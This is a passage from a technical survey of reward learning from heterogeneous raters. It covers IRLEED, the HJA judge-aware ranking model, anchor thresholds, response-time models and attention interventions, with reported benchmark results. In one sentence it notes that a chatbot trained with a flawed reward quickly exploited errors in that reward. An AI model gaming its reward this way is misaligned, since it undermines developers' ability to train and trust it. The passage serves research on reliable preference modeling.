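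Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood, but state that it is not the only maximiser. Every θ fits equally well if ε_i = u_i/β_i − θ, so the true reward, no reward and the opposite of the true reward all reach the same maximum, as the table shows. More demonstrations would make the estimates of u₁ and u₂ more precise, but would not help choose between the rows. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore do not guarantee that the true reward can be recovered. They also warn that the likelihood allows a shared reward of zero, with a separate reward for each demonstrator.

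In practice, the estimates depend on the training procedure. In the simplest experiments, IRLEED first fits θ until it converges, then updates the deviations and precisions, and runs this cycle twice. If the deviations start at zero and the precisions start equal, the first stage is an ordinary pooled fit, and later stages can only correct it.

For harder tasks, neural networks replace the weighted sums, and a penalty on the squared size of the deviations keeps them small. In most of these experiments, the deviation networks also use a tenth of the main network's learning rate. In the driving example, if the length of θ is fixed at 1 and each β_i takes its best value, the penalty is smallest at θ = (0.92, 0.38), halfway in angle between the two drivers. Using this penalty therefore assumes that people's deviations are small and scattered around the truth, and if most drivers share a mistake,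 θ will include it.

The penalty does not determine the overall scale. Halving θ and every ε_i while doubling every β_i leaves the predictions unchanged and cuts the penalty to a quarter of its value. IRLEED's general penalty on rewards depends only on β_i times the demonstrator's reward, so it cannot determine the scale either. Starting values, learning rates and training length therefore affect the size of the fitted precisions.

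### How IRLEED performed

The only experiments that checked the recovered reward used a gridworld, a small grid of cells with different rewards. Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators with 40 runs each, in 121 combinations of precision and accuracy. Averaged over these combinations, behaviour trained on IRLEED's reward scored 30.3 percent higher than behaviour trained on the pooled reward. In one example, demonstrators went to the wrong corner too often. The pooled method gave that corner too high a reward, and IRLEED corrected the error. IRLEED helped most when the demonstrators had high precision but large deviations.

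These conditions suited the method because the simulated demonstrators followed IRLEED's own formula and their deviations were independent draws with a mean of zero. The average of five such deviations is typically 45 percent as large as one of them, so a reward in the middle of the group is a good estimate. The experiments did not include a bias that all demonstrators shared.

A harder test used Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, with three simulated demonstrators. IRLEED builds on a pooled method called IQ. ILEED, an older method, estimates precision but not deviations. The table gives scores, relative to the best demonstrator, for training without practice in the game.

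| Demonstrators | IQ | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Noisy only | 1.05 | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Biased only | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Neither | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.98 |

IRLEED did best in the three flawed settings and had no advantage when the demonstrators were good. The figure of 1.34 is relative to the best noisy and biased demonstrator, which scored only 171. IRLEED reached about 229, below the 277 that the best unimpaired demonstrator scored. ILEED does not account for how an action affects later situations, so the gap between its scores and IRLEED's does not measure the value of the deviations alone.

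Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of people playing two Atari games with recordings of an expert program. Adding the human games raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in Space Invaders and from 8,049 to 9,336 in Qbert. IQ hardly improved, going from 754 to 755 in Space Invaders and from 8,092 to 8,182 in Qbert. Each score is an average of only five training runs.

The human players scored higher than the expert program, averaging 1,801 points against 1,285 in Space Invaders, so IRLEED was not filtering out careless people. But the players' recordings were web-browser screenshots with different colours and timing, and every method did badly when trained on them alone. The parameters for the human source probably absorbed this mismatch, which is neither noise nor taste. In another test, with a simulated hopping robot, IRLEED learned more than IQ from a mixture of good and bad demonstrations,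 but less than either method learned from the good ones alone.

### Sensitivity to a consensus

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence*, start from what comparisons can identify. They arrange the raters' utilities in a matrix S with one row per rater and one column per item. The entry S_ki is rater k's utility for item i as it appears in the log-odds, so it already includes the rationality coefficient. Their model, HJA for short, divides each entry into two parts:

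S_ki = γ_k μ_i + (U_k1 V_i1 + … + U_kr V_ir)

The first part is the consensus utility μ_i times the rater's sensitivity γ_k. The second part, the residual, contains r patterns of disagreement. V_i1 is item i's position on the first pattern, and U_k1 is how strongly rater k follows it. With r = 0, the model reduces to the coefficient-only model.

Many combinations of these parameters would give the same S, so the model imposes four conditions:

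- **Centring:** the consensus utilities sum to zero across items, and so do the positions on each pattern.
- **Scaling:** the sensitivities average 1 across raters, and the raters' loadings on each pattern sum to zero.
- **Orthogonality:** multiplying each item's μ_i by its position on a pattern and adding up the products gives zero, so no pattern contains any of the consensus.
- **Anchoring:** the patterns are orthogonal to one another, have a standard length, and appear in order of strength.

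Yu and colleagues prove that comparisons then determine every parameter, except that the signs of a pattern and its loadings can flip together. Their proof also shows how to calculate the parameters. If each rater's pairs connect all the items, the log-odds determine every difference within a row of S, and centring determines the row itself. Averaging the rows gives μ, because the sensitivities average 1 and the loadings average 0. The dot product of a row with μ, divided by the sum of the squared μ_i, gives that rater's γ_k. Subtracting γ_k μ from each row leaves the residual, which the singular value decomposition separates into patterns.

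The calculation fails if the rows average to zero, because there is then no consensus to measure sensitivity against. This happens when half the raters have one set of utilities and the other half have the exact opposite. The patterns must also differ in strength, or their order is arbitrary.

### Four readings of sensitivity and residual

Take four raters and the items A, B and C. Their average utilities are 1, 0 and −1, so these are the consensus.

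| Rater | Row of S (A, B, C) | γ | Residual | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0, −2 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | Follows the consensus closely |
| 2 | 1, 2, −3 | 2 | −1, 2, −1 | Responds to the consensus, but has strong preferences of their own |
| 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Answers at random, or has no preference |
| 4 | 1, −2, 1 | 0 | 1, −2, 1 | Disagrees consistently |

Rater 4, the dissenter from the earlier example, has zero sensitivity, as rater 3 does, but in rater 4's case this is because the utilities have no component along the consensus. A low γ_k therefore shows that a rater is careless only if the residual is also small. A rater with a high γ_k can still disagree with the consensus. Rater 2 has the same sensitivity as rater 1 but prefers B to A.

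In a set of AI judges' comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a platform for comparing chatbots, Yu and colleagues found that GLM-4.5-Air resembled rater 2. It had an unusually high sensitivity and an unusually large residual, so they describe it as a high-leverage judge and not simply a good one. In two other datasets, Llama-4-Scout at first looked like rater 3. When they removed GLM-4.5-Air and refitted the model, Llama-4-Scout had moderate sensitivity, although its answers had not changed.

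This can happen because the consensus is an average that includes every rater. A dissenter like rater 4 on a panel with nine ordinary raters would have a γ of 0.36 instead of 0, because a tenth of the consensus would come from the dissenter's utilities. Decisive raters also have more influence on the average than hesitant ones. HJA treats the scale of a rater's answers as intensity when it forms the consensus, whether the scale comes from strong preferences, careful answers or a perfectly consistent judge.

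The length of a rater's row, √(Σ S_ki²), is closer to a measure of consistency than γ_k is. It is 2.8 for rater 1, 3.7 for rater 2, 0 for rater 3 and 2.4 for rater 4. If rater 2 started answering less carefully and the consensus stayed the same, the sensitivity and the residual would shrink by the same factor. Their ratio would not change, so it describes the direction of the rater's taste. But the length still combines noise with strength of preference, and HJA does not separate the two.

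Yu and colleagues mention another version, in which γ_k multiplies both the consensus and the residual. In that version γ_k plays the role of β_k, but it has a definite value only because every rater's weight on the consensus is fixed at 1. This is the earlier convention of fixing one attribute's weight, with the consensus as the attribute. Such a model cannot represent rater 4, whose weight on the consensus is 0.

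The same conditions would give IRLEED a unique answer, since each product u_i is like a row of S with features in place of items. For the drivers with weights of (2, 2) and (4, 0), the consensus would be (3, 1) and the sensitivities 0.8 and 1.2. This consensus leans more toward the second driver than the consensus the penalty selects does, because the second driver's weights are larger.

### Fitting the model

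HJA starts with μ from a pooled Bradley-Terry fit and every sensitivity at 1. It also fits each rater separately, and takes the first residual patterns from the differences between these fits and the pooled one. It then repeats three steps:

1. With the items' parameters fixed, it updates the raters' sensitivities and loadings.
2. With the raters' parameters fixed, it updates the consensus and the items' positions on the patterns.
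3. It restores the conditions that the first two steps have disturbed, without changing S.

The first two steps penalize large moves, which keeps the updates stable. The third removes any consensus component from a pattern and adjusts the raters' γ to compensate. Suppose μ is (1, 0, −1), a pattern has drifted to (2, −2, 0), and a rater has γ = 1 and a loading of 1. The pattern is the sum of μ and (1, −2, 1). Subtracting μ from the pattern and raising the rater's γ to 2 leaves the rater's row unchanged at (3, −2, −1).

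Yu and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges quickly if it starts close enough to a well-defined solution. It could settle on a worse solution if it starts elsewhere. They choose the number of patterns by testing predictions on held-out comparisons or by using the BIC. They also derive confidence intervals that become accurate as the same raters answer more questions, so the panel can stay small.

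### How HJA performed

In one simulation, the pooled ranking was wrong because of a hidden variable, the type of task. The tasks were 65 percent coding and 35 percent maths, but no model was given these labels. Six judges were reliable only on maths and three only on coding. Item A was better at coding by 1.3 and item B was better at maths by 0.8, so A was better overall by 0.65 × 1.3 − 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.57.

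Each maths judge picked A 33 percent of the time, and each coding judge picked it 82 percent of the time. Together they picked A 49 percent of the time, so the pooled model tended to rank B first. In 50 runs, the pooled model never ranked A above B, while the coefficient-only model ranked A above B in 35 and HJA in 48. HJA correctly predicted 71 percent of held-out choices, compared with about 55 percent for the other two models.

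HJA had an advantage beyond its residual term. The log-odds for A were 1.55 for a coding judge and −0.73 for a maths judge, and averaged 0.03 across the panel, so averaging log-odds slightly favours A, although counting votes favours B. The coding judges were more decisive because more of the tasks were in their field, so they deserved more influence. If they had been decisive for a worse reason, such as a fondness for long answers, the same averaging could have biased the model.

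Yu and colleagues also tested HJA on four datasets in which AI judges compared language models. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that each method predicted correctly.

| Dataset | Judges | Models compared | Pooled | Coefficient only | HJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 10 | 20 | 58 | 58 | 65 |
| MT-Bench | 20 | 6 | 70 | 70 | 76 |
| UltraFeedback | 20 | 17 | 61 | 62 | 70 |
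| In-house | 18 | 45 | 61 | 61 | 62 |

HJA gained 6 to 8 points on the three public datasets but only 1 on the dataset Xu and colleagues collected themselves. The judges in that dataset may have disagreed less, or in ways that a few patterns could not describe.

Accuracy is an unfair test of the coefficient-only model, which looks almost useless by that measure here. A positive coefficient changes the confidence of a prediction but not the predicted winner, so it can improve accuracy only indirectly, by changing the shared ranking. Raj found the same on PRISM, where personal slopes and offsets left the accuracy on pairs at 68.34 percent but reduced the average log-likelihood loss by 5.7 percent. A developer who needs calibrated probabilities could therefore benefit from coefficients even when they don't improve accuracy.

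HJA's ranking was also the most stable when Yu and colleagues added ten noisy judges to the Chatbot Arena data. Under HJA, 82 percent of the ranked models kept their original position, compared with 46 percent under the coefficient-only model and 21 percent under the pooled one. On the in-house data, the figures were 33 percent for HJA, 36 percent for the coefficient-only model and 12 percent for the pooled one. Each method's new ranking was compared with its own earlier one, so these figures measure stability, not correctness.

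A single biased source did much more damage. It supplied about as many comparisons as all the original judges together and always preferred models from the bottom third of the ranking to the rest. The table shows the rank correlation between each method's new ranking and its original one.

| Dataset | Pooled | Coefficient only | HJA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| MT-Bench | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
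| UltraFeedback | −0.26 | −0.27 | 0.62 |
| In-house | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

HJA kept a useful part of the ranking only on UltraFeedback, and on the in-house data all three rankings partly reversed. A residual can absorb only the part of a bias that stays out of the consensus. A source with perfectly consistent preferences has very large fitted utilities, which enter the average directly. Yu and colleagues say that HJA cannot certify a ranking when judges may be adversarial.

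### Other models that combine the two

Some models add only an offset to the coefficient. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, asked eight psychiatric clinicians to rate the possible answers to 57 questions about triage and documentation, where experts often disagree. They turned the ratings into comparisons and fitted

log-odds_k(i over j) = c_k + α_k(μ_i − μ_j)

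The slope α_k is a rationality coefficient. To identify the parameters, the model constrains the utilities for each question to sum to zero and uses penalties to pull each c_k toward 0 and each α_k toward 1. It also keeps c_k between −3 and 3 and α_k between 0.5 and 2, although removing these limits made little difference.

Lamparth and colleagues introduced the two parameters partly because some experts accept more answers than others. But leniency cancels out of comparisons, and c_k does not depend on which answers the expert is comparing. With c_k = 1, the model predicts that an expert will choose the answer listed first in the data 73 percent of the time when two answers are equally good, so c_k acts as a position offset. The model has no parameter for an expert's preference for a particular kind of treatment. Unlike plain Bradley-Terry, it ranked the question author's preferred answer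 in the top three every time, but this result does not show which parameter helped.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a similar model to the probabilities that AI judges report. For comparison i between candidates A and B, judge j's log-odds for A are

a_j q_i + b_j + effects of the presentation + noise

Here q_i is the preference that the judges share, a_j is judge j's sensitivity to it, and b_j is judge j's lean toward A across all comparisons. As with the group offsets in BARP, the formula alone cannot separate a lean that all judges share from a real preference, so a convention or a prior has to set the zero point.

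Models that give each rater a full set of utility parameters usually omit the rationality coefficient or, like the model of Shen and colleagues, fix it by convention. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) includes a rationality parameter in its description of raters, but learns their tastes with LoRe, which omits that parameter.

### When the extra parameters are worth fitting

HJA has far fewer parameters than a model with separate utilities for each rater, but many more than a pooled model when there are many raters. The table gives the number of free parameters for the Chatbot Arena data and for 1,000 raters judging 200 items.

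| Model | Chatbot Arena | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 19 | 199 |
| Coefficient only | 28 | 1,198 |
| HJA with one pattern | 54 | 2,394 |
| Separate utilities for each rater | 190 | 199,000 |

The BIC gives a rough idea of how much disagreement would justify the residual. Each extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by half the logarithm of the number of comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, with 9,937 comparisons, the 26 parameters for one pattern must add about 120 in total, or 0.012 per comparison. Fairly mild differences in taste are enough to produce this gain. For example, if the simpler model puts a pair at 50 percent, learning that a rater's true probability is 58 percent would produce it.

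If each of the 1,000 raters answers 50 questions, the required gain is 0.13 per comparison. To achieve that gain, the true probability on a typical comparison would have to be about 75 percent where the simpler model predicts 50 percent. Using a hierarchical model to shrink the raters' loadings can reduce the required gain.

The crowd also fails HJA's main condition for identification, because connecting 200 items takes at least 199 different pairs and each rater has only 50 answers. If none of a rater's pairs links two groups of items, that rater's answers do not show how the groups compare. Yu and colleagues prove that other raters' answers can supply the missing comparison if the shared patterns are restrictive enough, but they advise against relying on this because that restriction is hard to check. HJA is therefore better suited to a small panel of AI judges than to a large crowd of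 people. In RLHF, where most responses appear in only one comparison, the items would also need features, as in IRLEED.

Liu and colleagues mention models that compute a rater's coefficient from information such as demographics, so that new raters need no new parameters. But Raj found that six characteristics, including age, education and political orientation, explained almost none of the variation in PRISM participants' slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it accounted for 1.8 percent of the variance.

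Extra parameters can make results worse when the differences they describe do not exist. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) fits a model of a single AI judge, with terms for its position bias and for features such as length. When the simulated judge had no bias, this model found 79 percent of the truly best items, while plain Bradley-Terry found 86 percent. A prior that pulled the bias terms toward zero did not prevent the loss. HJA remained stable in a comparable test with one unnecessary pattern, but that test had only four judges and eight items.

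Held-out data can help with the decision. In simulations with 3,000 comparisons, Yu and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the number of patterns of disagreement. It selected none in all 50 runs when raters differed only in sensitivity, and in 48 of 50 when a random tenth of the answers were reversed. It always selected at least one when there was a real pattern. When it selected none, they checked whether the raters' sensitivities could all be equal, in which case the pooled model would be enough. These checks show whether the data support a more detailed description of the raters, but calling γ_k or β_k a noise level requires a different kind of evidence.

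## Further evidence that can separate noise from utility

Even repeated comparisons show only how large a rater's utility differences are relative to the rater's noise. To separate noise from strength of preference, researchers need to either find another measurement that the two affect differently or assume that one of them stays fixed. Choice economists recommend looking for such measurements, but each kind depends on its own assumptions.

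### Obvious test questions

Lapses are the easiest kind of noise to isolate. They happen as often on easy questions as on hard ones, so the error rate on questions with very wide utility gaps between the options estimates the lapse rate.

An earlier example included two careless raters, one with β = 0.57 and one who guesses on 40 percent of questions. If each answers 20 questions with a gap of 8, the rater with the low β has a 2 percent chance of making two or more mistakes, and the guesser has a 93 percent chance.

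The gap between the two items must be wide for every rater, including dissenters, so the answer should not depend on taste. The difference must also be easy to see, because even a conscientious rater can miss a large difference that is hidden. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the items are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle error.

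Raters may also recognise test questions and concentrate only on those, which makes the estimated lapse rate too low. Even a perfect test doesn't measure how strong a rater's preferences are, because a careful rater with mild preferences and a noisy rater with strong ones can both pass.

### Judging against fixed thresholds

A comparison shows which response is better but not whether either is good. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) supplements comparisons with judgements of single responses against a low and a high standard, called anchors.

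In their model, each response i has a mean utility r_i and a spread s_i. Whenever someone judges the response, its utility is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The probability that i beats j is

P(i over j) = Φ[(r_i − r_j)/√(s_i² + s_j²)]

where Φ turns a number into a probability as σ does, but with the normal curve.

Fang and colleagues prove that comparisons cannot uniquely determine the means and spreads. Adding a constant to every mean leaves the comparison probabilities unchanged, as does multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number. If a prompt has only two responses, the means and spreads are even less constrained, because there is only one probability for two means and two spreads.

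They then prove that two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, are enough. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that a response passes the lower and the higher threshold, and let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers that Φ turns into q₁ and q₂. Each z equals (r − τ)/s, which gives two equations with the solution

s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. A response that passes the lower threshold 93 percent of the time and the higher one 31 percent of the time has z-values of 1.5 and −0.5, so its spread is 1 and its mean is 0.5. A response with pass rates of 77 and 40 percent has the same mean but a spread of 2. The two would tie in a comparison, although judgements of the second vary twice as much.

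The method uses the distance between the thresholds as the unit of utility, so it assumes that everyone has the same thresholds. If thresholds could differ between raters, doubling a rater's utilities, noise and thresholds together would not change the rater's answers, and noise and intensity would be confounded again.

In simulations that met the assumptions, the model recovered both the means and the spreads. It clearly outperformed the same model without anchors even when 40 percent of the anchor labels were wrong.

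The real datasets contained no human judgements against thresholds, so Fang and colleagues made anchor labels from machine scores. They scored each response with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with an AI judge, and set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. They tested the trained models on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses. With MultiPref as training data, plain Bradley-Terry was right 71.7 percent of the time, the model with spreads but no anchors 73.2 percent, and the model with Skywork anchors 82.1 percent. With HelpSteer3, the figures were 79.4, 78.7 and 82.7 percent. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, a model trained on MultiPref with anchors from the AI judge DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 58.2 percent, below plain Bradley-Terry's 59.3.

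The anchors also helped when Fang and colleagues used the rewards to train a chatbot. Without the anchors, the model with spreads soon led the chatbot to exploit errors in the reward. But these gains may come from the additional knowledge in the machine scores, whether or not the spreads are correct. Each machine gives each response a single score, so the anchor labels contain no information about how much people's judgements vary.

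Even with human anchors, the squared spread would be the average variance within raters plus the variance between them, because the model has no index for the rater. Separating the two requires repeated judgements from the same rater, as it does with comparisons.

Leniency causes a further problem because it cancels out of comparisons but not out of threshold judgements. Suppose every rater consistently puts A above B by exactly 1, but leniency varies across raters with a standard deviation of 1. The anchors then give both responses a spread of 1, and the formula predicts that 76 percent of raters will choose A, when in fact all of them will.

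### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains this as a gradual build-up of evidence. A running total starts at zero and moves up and down at random while drifting at a rate v, the utility gap between A and B. The rater picks A when the total reaches a boundary b, and B when it reaches −b. This gives

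log-odds(A over B) = 2bv

average time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The rationality coefficient is therefore 2b. A rater who waits for more evidence is slower and makes fewer mistakes.

Choices determine only the product bv, but the average response time gives a second equation. The careful rater with β = 4 and a utility gap of 0.5 and the noisy rater with β = 0.5 and a gap of 4 both pick A 88 percent of the time. However, the careful rater takes 3.05 on average, in the model's units, and the noisy one takes 0.05.

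Response times also help measure large utility gaps, where choices add little information. With β = 1, doubling the gap from 4 to 8 raises the share of correct choices only from 98 to 99.97 percent, but it halves the average response time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) likewise reports that response times add information about the strength of a preference when the preference is strong.

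*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) proves that response times can help reveal preferences without assuming a particular distribution of noise. If the noise is skewed, the item a rater picks more often may not be the one they prefer. Suppose A's momentary utility minus B's is 1 on 60 percent of occasions and −3 on the rest. The rater usually picks A, although the average difference of −0.6 favours B. However, the rater should choose B faster, because the difference is larger on those occasions. These faster choices are a sign that the majority of choices may not reveal the rater's preference.

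Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that a rater prefers A if, within every time limit, the rater picks A at least as often as B. If larger momentary gaps always produce faster answers, this means that large gaps in favour of A are at least as common as equally large gaps in favour of B, so the average gap cannot favour B. In a 2018 version, they add that standard drift-diffusion models always satisfy the condition, and that if the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between items the rater has never compared. The theorem concerns which item a rater prefers, and does not show whether one rater's preference is stronger than another's.

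Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use times to estimate the average utility gap in a population, which anonymous comparisons alone cannot reveal. Their method needs only one anonymous answer from each person, but it assumes that everyone has the same boundary. It works in two steps:

1. It estimates the boundary from the fastest answers. Over a very short time the drift hardly matters, so the rarity of very fast answers depends mainly on b.
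2. It scores each choice as +1 or −1 and multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time and b. The weights are such that a person's score equals their utility gap on average, so the mean score estimates the population's average gap.

In the earlier example of combining preferences, three raters have log-odds of 3, −1 and −1 for A over B. If all have β = 1, their average utility gap is one third in favour of A, although their pooled votes narrowly favour B. The first rater's average response time is 0.15 and the others' is 0.23, and this difference lets the method recover the average gap.

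In simulations with a common boundary, the method's error kept falling as the data grew, while the error of a Bradley-Terry fit levelled off. Echenique and colleagues also tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the method's estimate of the average preference direction was about 3.6 degrees from the target, compared with about 6.5 for Bradley-Terry. But the target was the average of weights fitted to each person's choices, and those weights already combine utility with noise, so a closer estimate does not show that the method separated the two.

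### When raters are slow for other reasons

The method of Echenique and colleagues assumes that all raters share a boundary, and therefore a β, so it rules out per-rater coefficients. They show that if boundaries differ, the estimated boundary approaches the lowest one in the population as the data grow. For example, if 5 percent of raters rush with b = 0.5 and the rest have b = 2, the estimate tends toward 0.5. They suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observable group, such as the users of one annotation interface, but this does not help if raters within a group differ. With many linked answers from each rater, researchers could instead fit a boundary for each person.

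Counting reading time as decision time also distorts the estimates. Suppose a rater has v = 1 and b = 1, which gives log-odds of 2 and an average decision time of 0.76. If the rater also spends 0.76 reading, the two equations give v = 0.71 and b = 1.41. A slow reader therefore appears to be a more careful rater with weaker preferences. Echenique and colleagues extend their method to a reading time that is the same on every question, but leave variable reading times for future work. Reading times will vary for chatbot answers because they differ greatly in length.

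The drift-diffusion model also assumes that the evidence is equally noisy for everyone. If a rater's utility gap, boundary and evidence noise were all twice as large, their choices and response times would stay the same. Response times can therefore separate strength of preference from haste, but not from poor perception or wandering attention.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a training objective that prevents small errors in the estimated response-time model from biasing the reward. The objective does not protect against a model that omits a major reason why people respond slowly.

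*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) ranks each rater's answers separately from fastest to slowest, then trains a shared utility so that faster answers tend to have larger utility gaps. A rater who takes twice as long over everything produces the same ranking, so a rater's overall speed doesn't affect training. However, this also means the method cannot use response times to learn whether one rater's preferences are stronger than another's.

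In simulations where raters differed in speed, ResponseRank matched Bradley-Terry with 61 to 83 percent as much data. On MultiPref, response times did not help. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the annotators' other tasks, such as justifying their choices, obscured the time they spent deciding. When agreement between annotators replaced response time as the sign of a strong preference, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 3 percentage points higher than with Bradley-Terry. But agreement depends on how many people share a preference as well as how strongly they hold it.

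Response times are more clearly useful in a simpler task that Xing analysed. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time was very weak evidence about the size of the difference, carrying 0.035 bits of information, but a single choice carried only 0.0001 bits.

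### A common yardstick

If every rater values some attribute equally, differences in how strongly they respond to it must come from β. In the bar task, the experimenters set the true difference and everyone was looking for the same correct answer. Xing found that the log-odds of a correct choice rose by 0.45 to 2.70 per unit of difference, depending on the person. We can treat these slopes as rationality coefficients for the task, although they combine attention, effort and eyesight.

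A developer could measure a rater's β on factual questions like these and use it to infer utilities from the same rater's answers to questions of taste. Suppose the rater's log-odds of choosing a formal reply over a casual one are 2. The utility gap is then 4 if the factual questions give β = 0.5, and 1 if they give β = 2. This assumes that the rater is equally noisy on both kinds of question, but someone who is bad at judging angles may know exactly which tone they like.

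Money is a more general measure, and the electricity auction described earlier uses it. But a rater may respond weakly to price because they are wealthy or because they are careless, so money can be used to measure β only if a euro is worth the same to every rater. That assumption is unsafe for a system meant to compare how much outcomes matter to rich and poor people.

A second yardstick gives a partial check. If one rater's β comes out at twice another's when estimated from choices about money, but at half the other's when estimated from factual questions, at least one of the assumptions behind these estimates is wrong. Agreement between the two yardsticks is weaker evidence, because a rater who cares half as much about everything will look equally noisy on both.

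### Conditions that should affect only noise

Researchers can also measure something that might change β, such as fatigue, expertise or the difficulty of the question, and assume that it doesn't affect taste. Economists call this assumption an exclusion restriction. If a rater's log-odds halve at the end of a long shift, researchers would attribute the change to β. This identifies the relative change in β but not its level, because the scale of the rater's utilities is still unknown.

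The assumption that fatigue changes only β can be tested, because a change in β scales all of a rater's effective weights by the same factor. Suppose a rater's effective weights on accuracy and brevity are 2 and 1 in the morning. If fatigue only halves β, they should be 1 and 0.5 in the evening. If they are 1 and 1 instead, the rater's taste has shifted toward brevity, perhaps because long answers are more tedious to read when tired. Even weights of 1 and 0.5 would not prove the assumption, because a tired rater, like a hurried one, may care less about both accuracy and brevity.

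Expertise is even less likely to affect only noise. A doctor who notices a dangerous dose in a chatbot's answer gives that answer a lower utility than a layperson does. A model in which expertise affects only β will treat the doctor as a more reliable judge of everything, including tone.

Difficulty varies between questions as well as raters, and ignoring it can reverse a ranking. Xing gives an example with three items, where A is better than B and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is easy to see. Suppose raters compare each pair equally often and choose A over B 60 percent of the time, A over C 60 percent and B over C 88 percent. The majority is correct for every pair, but a Bradley-Terry fit gives A, B and C utilities of 0.98, 1.11 and 0, which ranks B first. A developer might try to correct this by letting β fall with response length, since long texts are harder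 to compare, but length also affects taste because many raters like or dislike it.

### Changing the rater's attention

Instead of waiting for attention to vary, researchers could change it deliberately. Xing models the log-odds on a question as

log-odds = η + βΔ

Here Δ is the utility gap the rater would see after full consideration, β is the attention the rater gives this question, and η is a default, such as a pull toward a familiar format. Suppose raters pick A over B 60 percent of the time, a log-odds of 0.405. All of these explanations fit:

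| Gap Δ | Attention β | Default η | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.405 | 1 | 0 | A is slightly better |
| 4.05 | 0.1 | 0 | A is much better, but the difference is hidden |
| −1 | 1 | 1.405 | B is better, but the default favours A |

Xing proves that this ambiguity is general. If each pair can have its own default, any set of utilities fits the comparisons. Without defaults, any utilities that agree with the majority on every pair still fit if attention can vary from pair to pair.

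Repeating the question under conditions that raise attention could rule out some explanations. If attention doubles, the log-odds rise to 0.81 in the first two rows but fall to −0.595 in the third, making B the more likely choice. The default cancels out of the change in log-odds, so the direction of the change shows which item is better. But doubling attention does not distinguish a small utility gap from a large one masked by inattention. That would require bringing attention to a known level. If β were set to 1 in every case, the log-odds would stay at 0.405 in the first row and rise to 4.05 in the second.

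Raising attention can also help far more than collecting extra answers. Suppose we know that one of two items is better by 1 but not which, and we want to be wrong at most 5 percent of the time. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 325 answers at β = 0.1 and at least 82 at β = 0.2.

Xing suggests developing assistance that demonstrably shifts attention, and measuring response time or effort as a sign of how much information raters take in. Existing proposals for helping people supervise AI, such as having two systems debate in front of a human judge, would be useful in this framework if they raised β on the comparisons that matter. Xing did not test any of these interventions.

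Xing found indirect evidence in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes, which contained more cyclic preferences than sampling error around a single set of utilities would produce. Uneven attention could cause the excess, but so could combining voters with different tastes.

An intervention must also leave taste unchanged, which is hard to guarantee. A checklist that mentions safety may help raters notice a danger, but it may also make them care more about safety. A debate may persuade the judge instead of informing them. In both cases Δ changes along with β, and the researcher would mistake a change in preference for a reduction in noise.

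The table compares the six kinds of evidence. Intensity means the size of a rater's utilities.

| Evidence | Separates lapses from taste? | Separates noise from intensity? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious test questions | Yes, if the answer does not depend on taste | No | About 20 extra questions per rater |
| Two fixed thresholds | Only with repeated, linked judgements | Yes, if raters share the thresholds and their judgements are linked | Several judgements of each response per rater |
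| Response times | Weakly, since very fast answers may be guesses | Partly, if evidence is equally noisy for everyone | Cheap to record, but reading time needs modelling |
| Common yardstick | Only if it has a factual answer | Yes, by assumption | Extra questions with known differences |
| Measured conditions | Only if taste stays fixed | Changes in noise only | Extra records, and answers under several conditions |
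| Changed attention | Partly, if taste stays fixed | Changes in noise only, unless attention reaches a known level | Repeated questions and an intervention that works |
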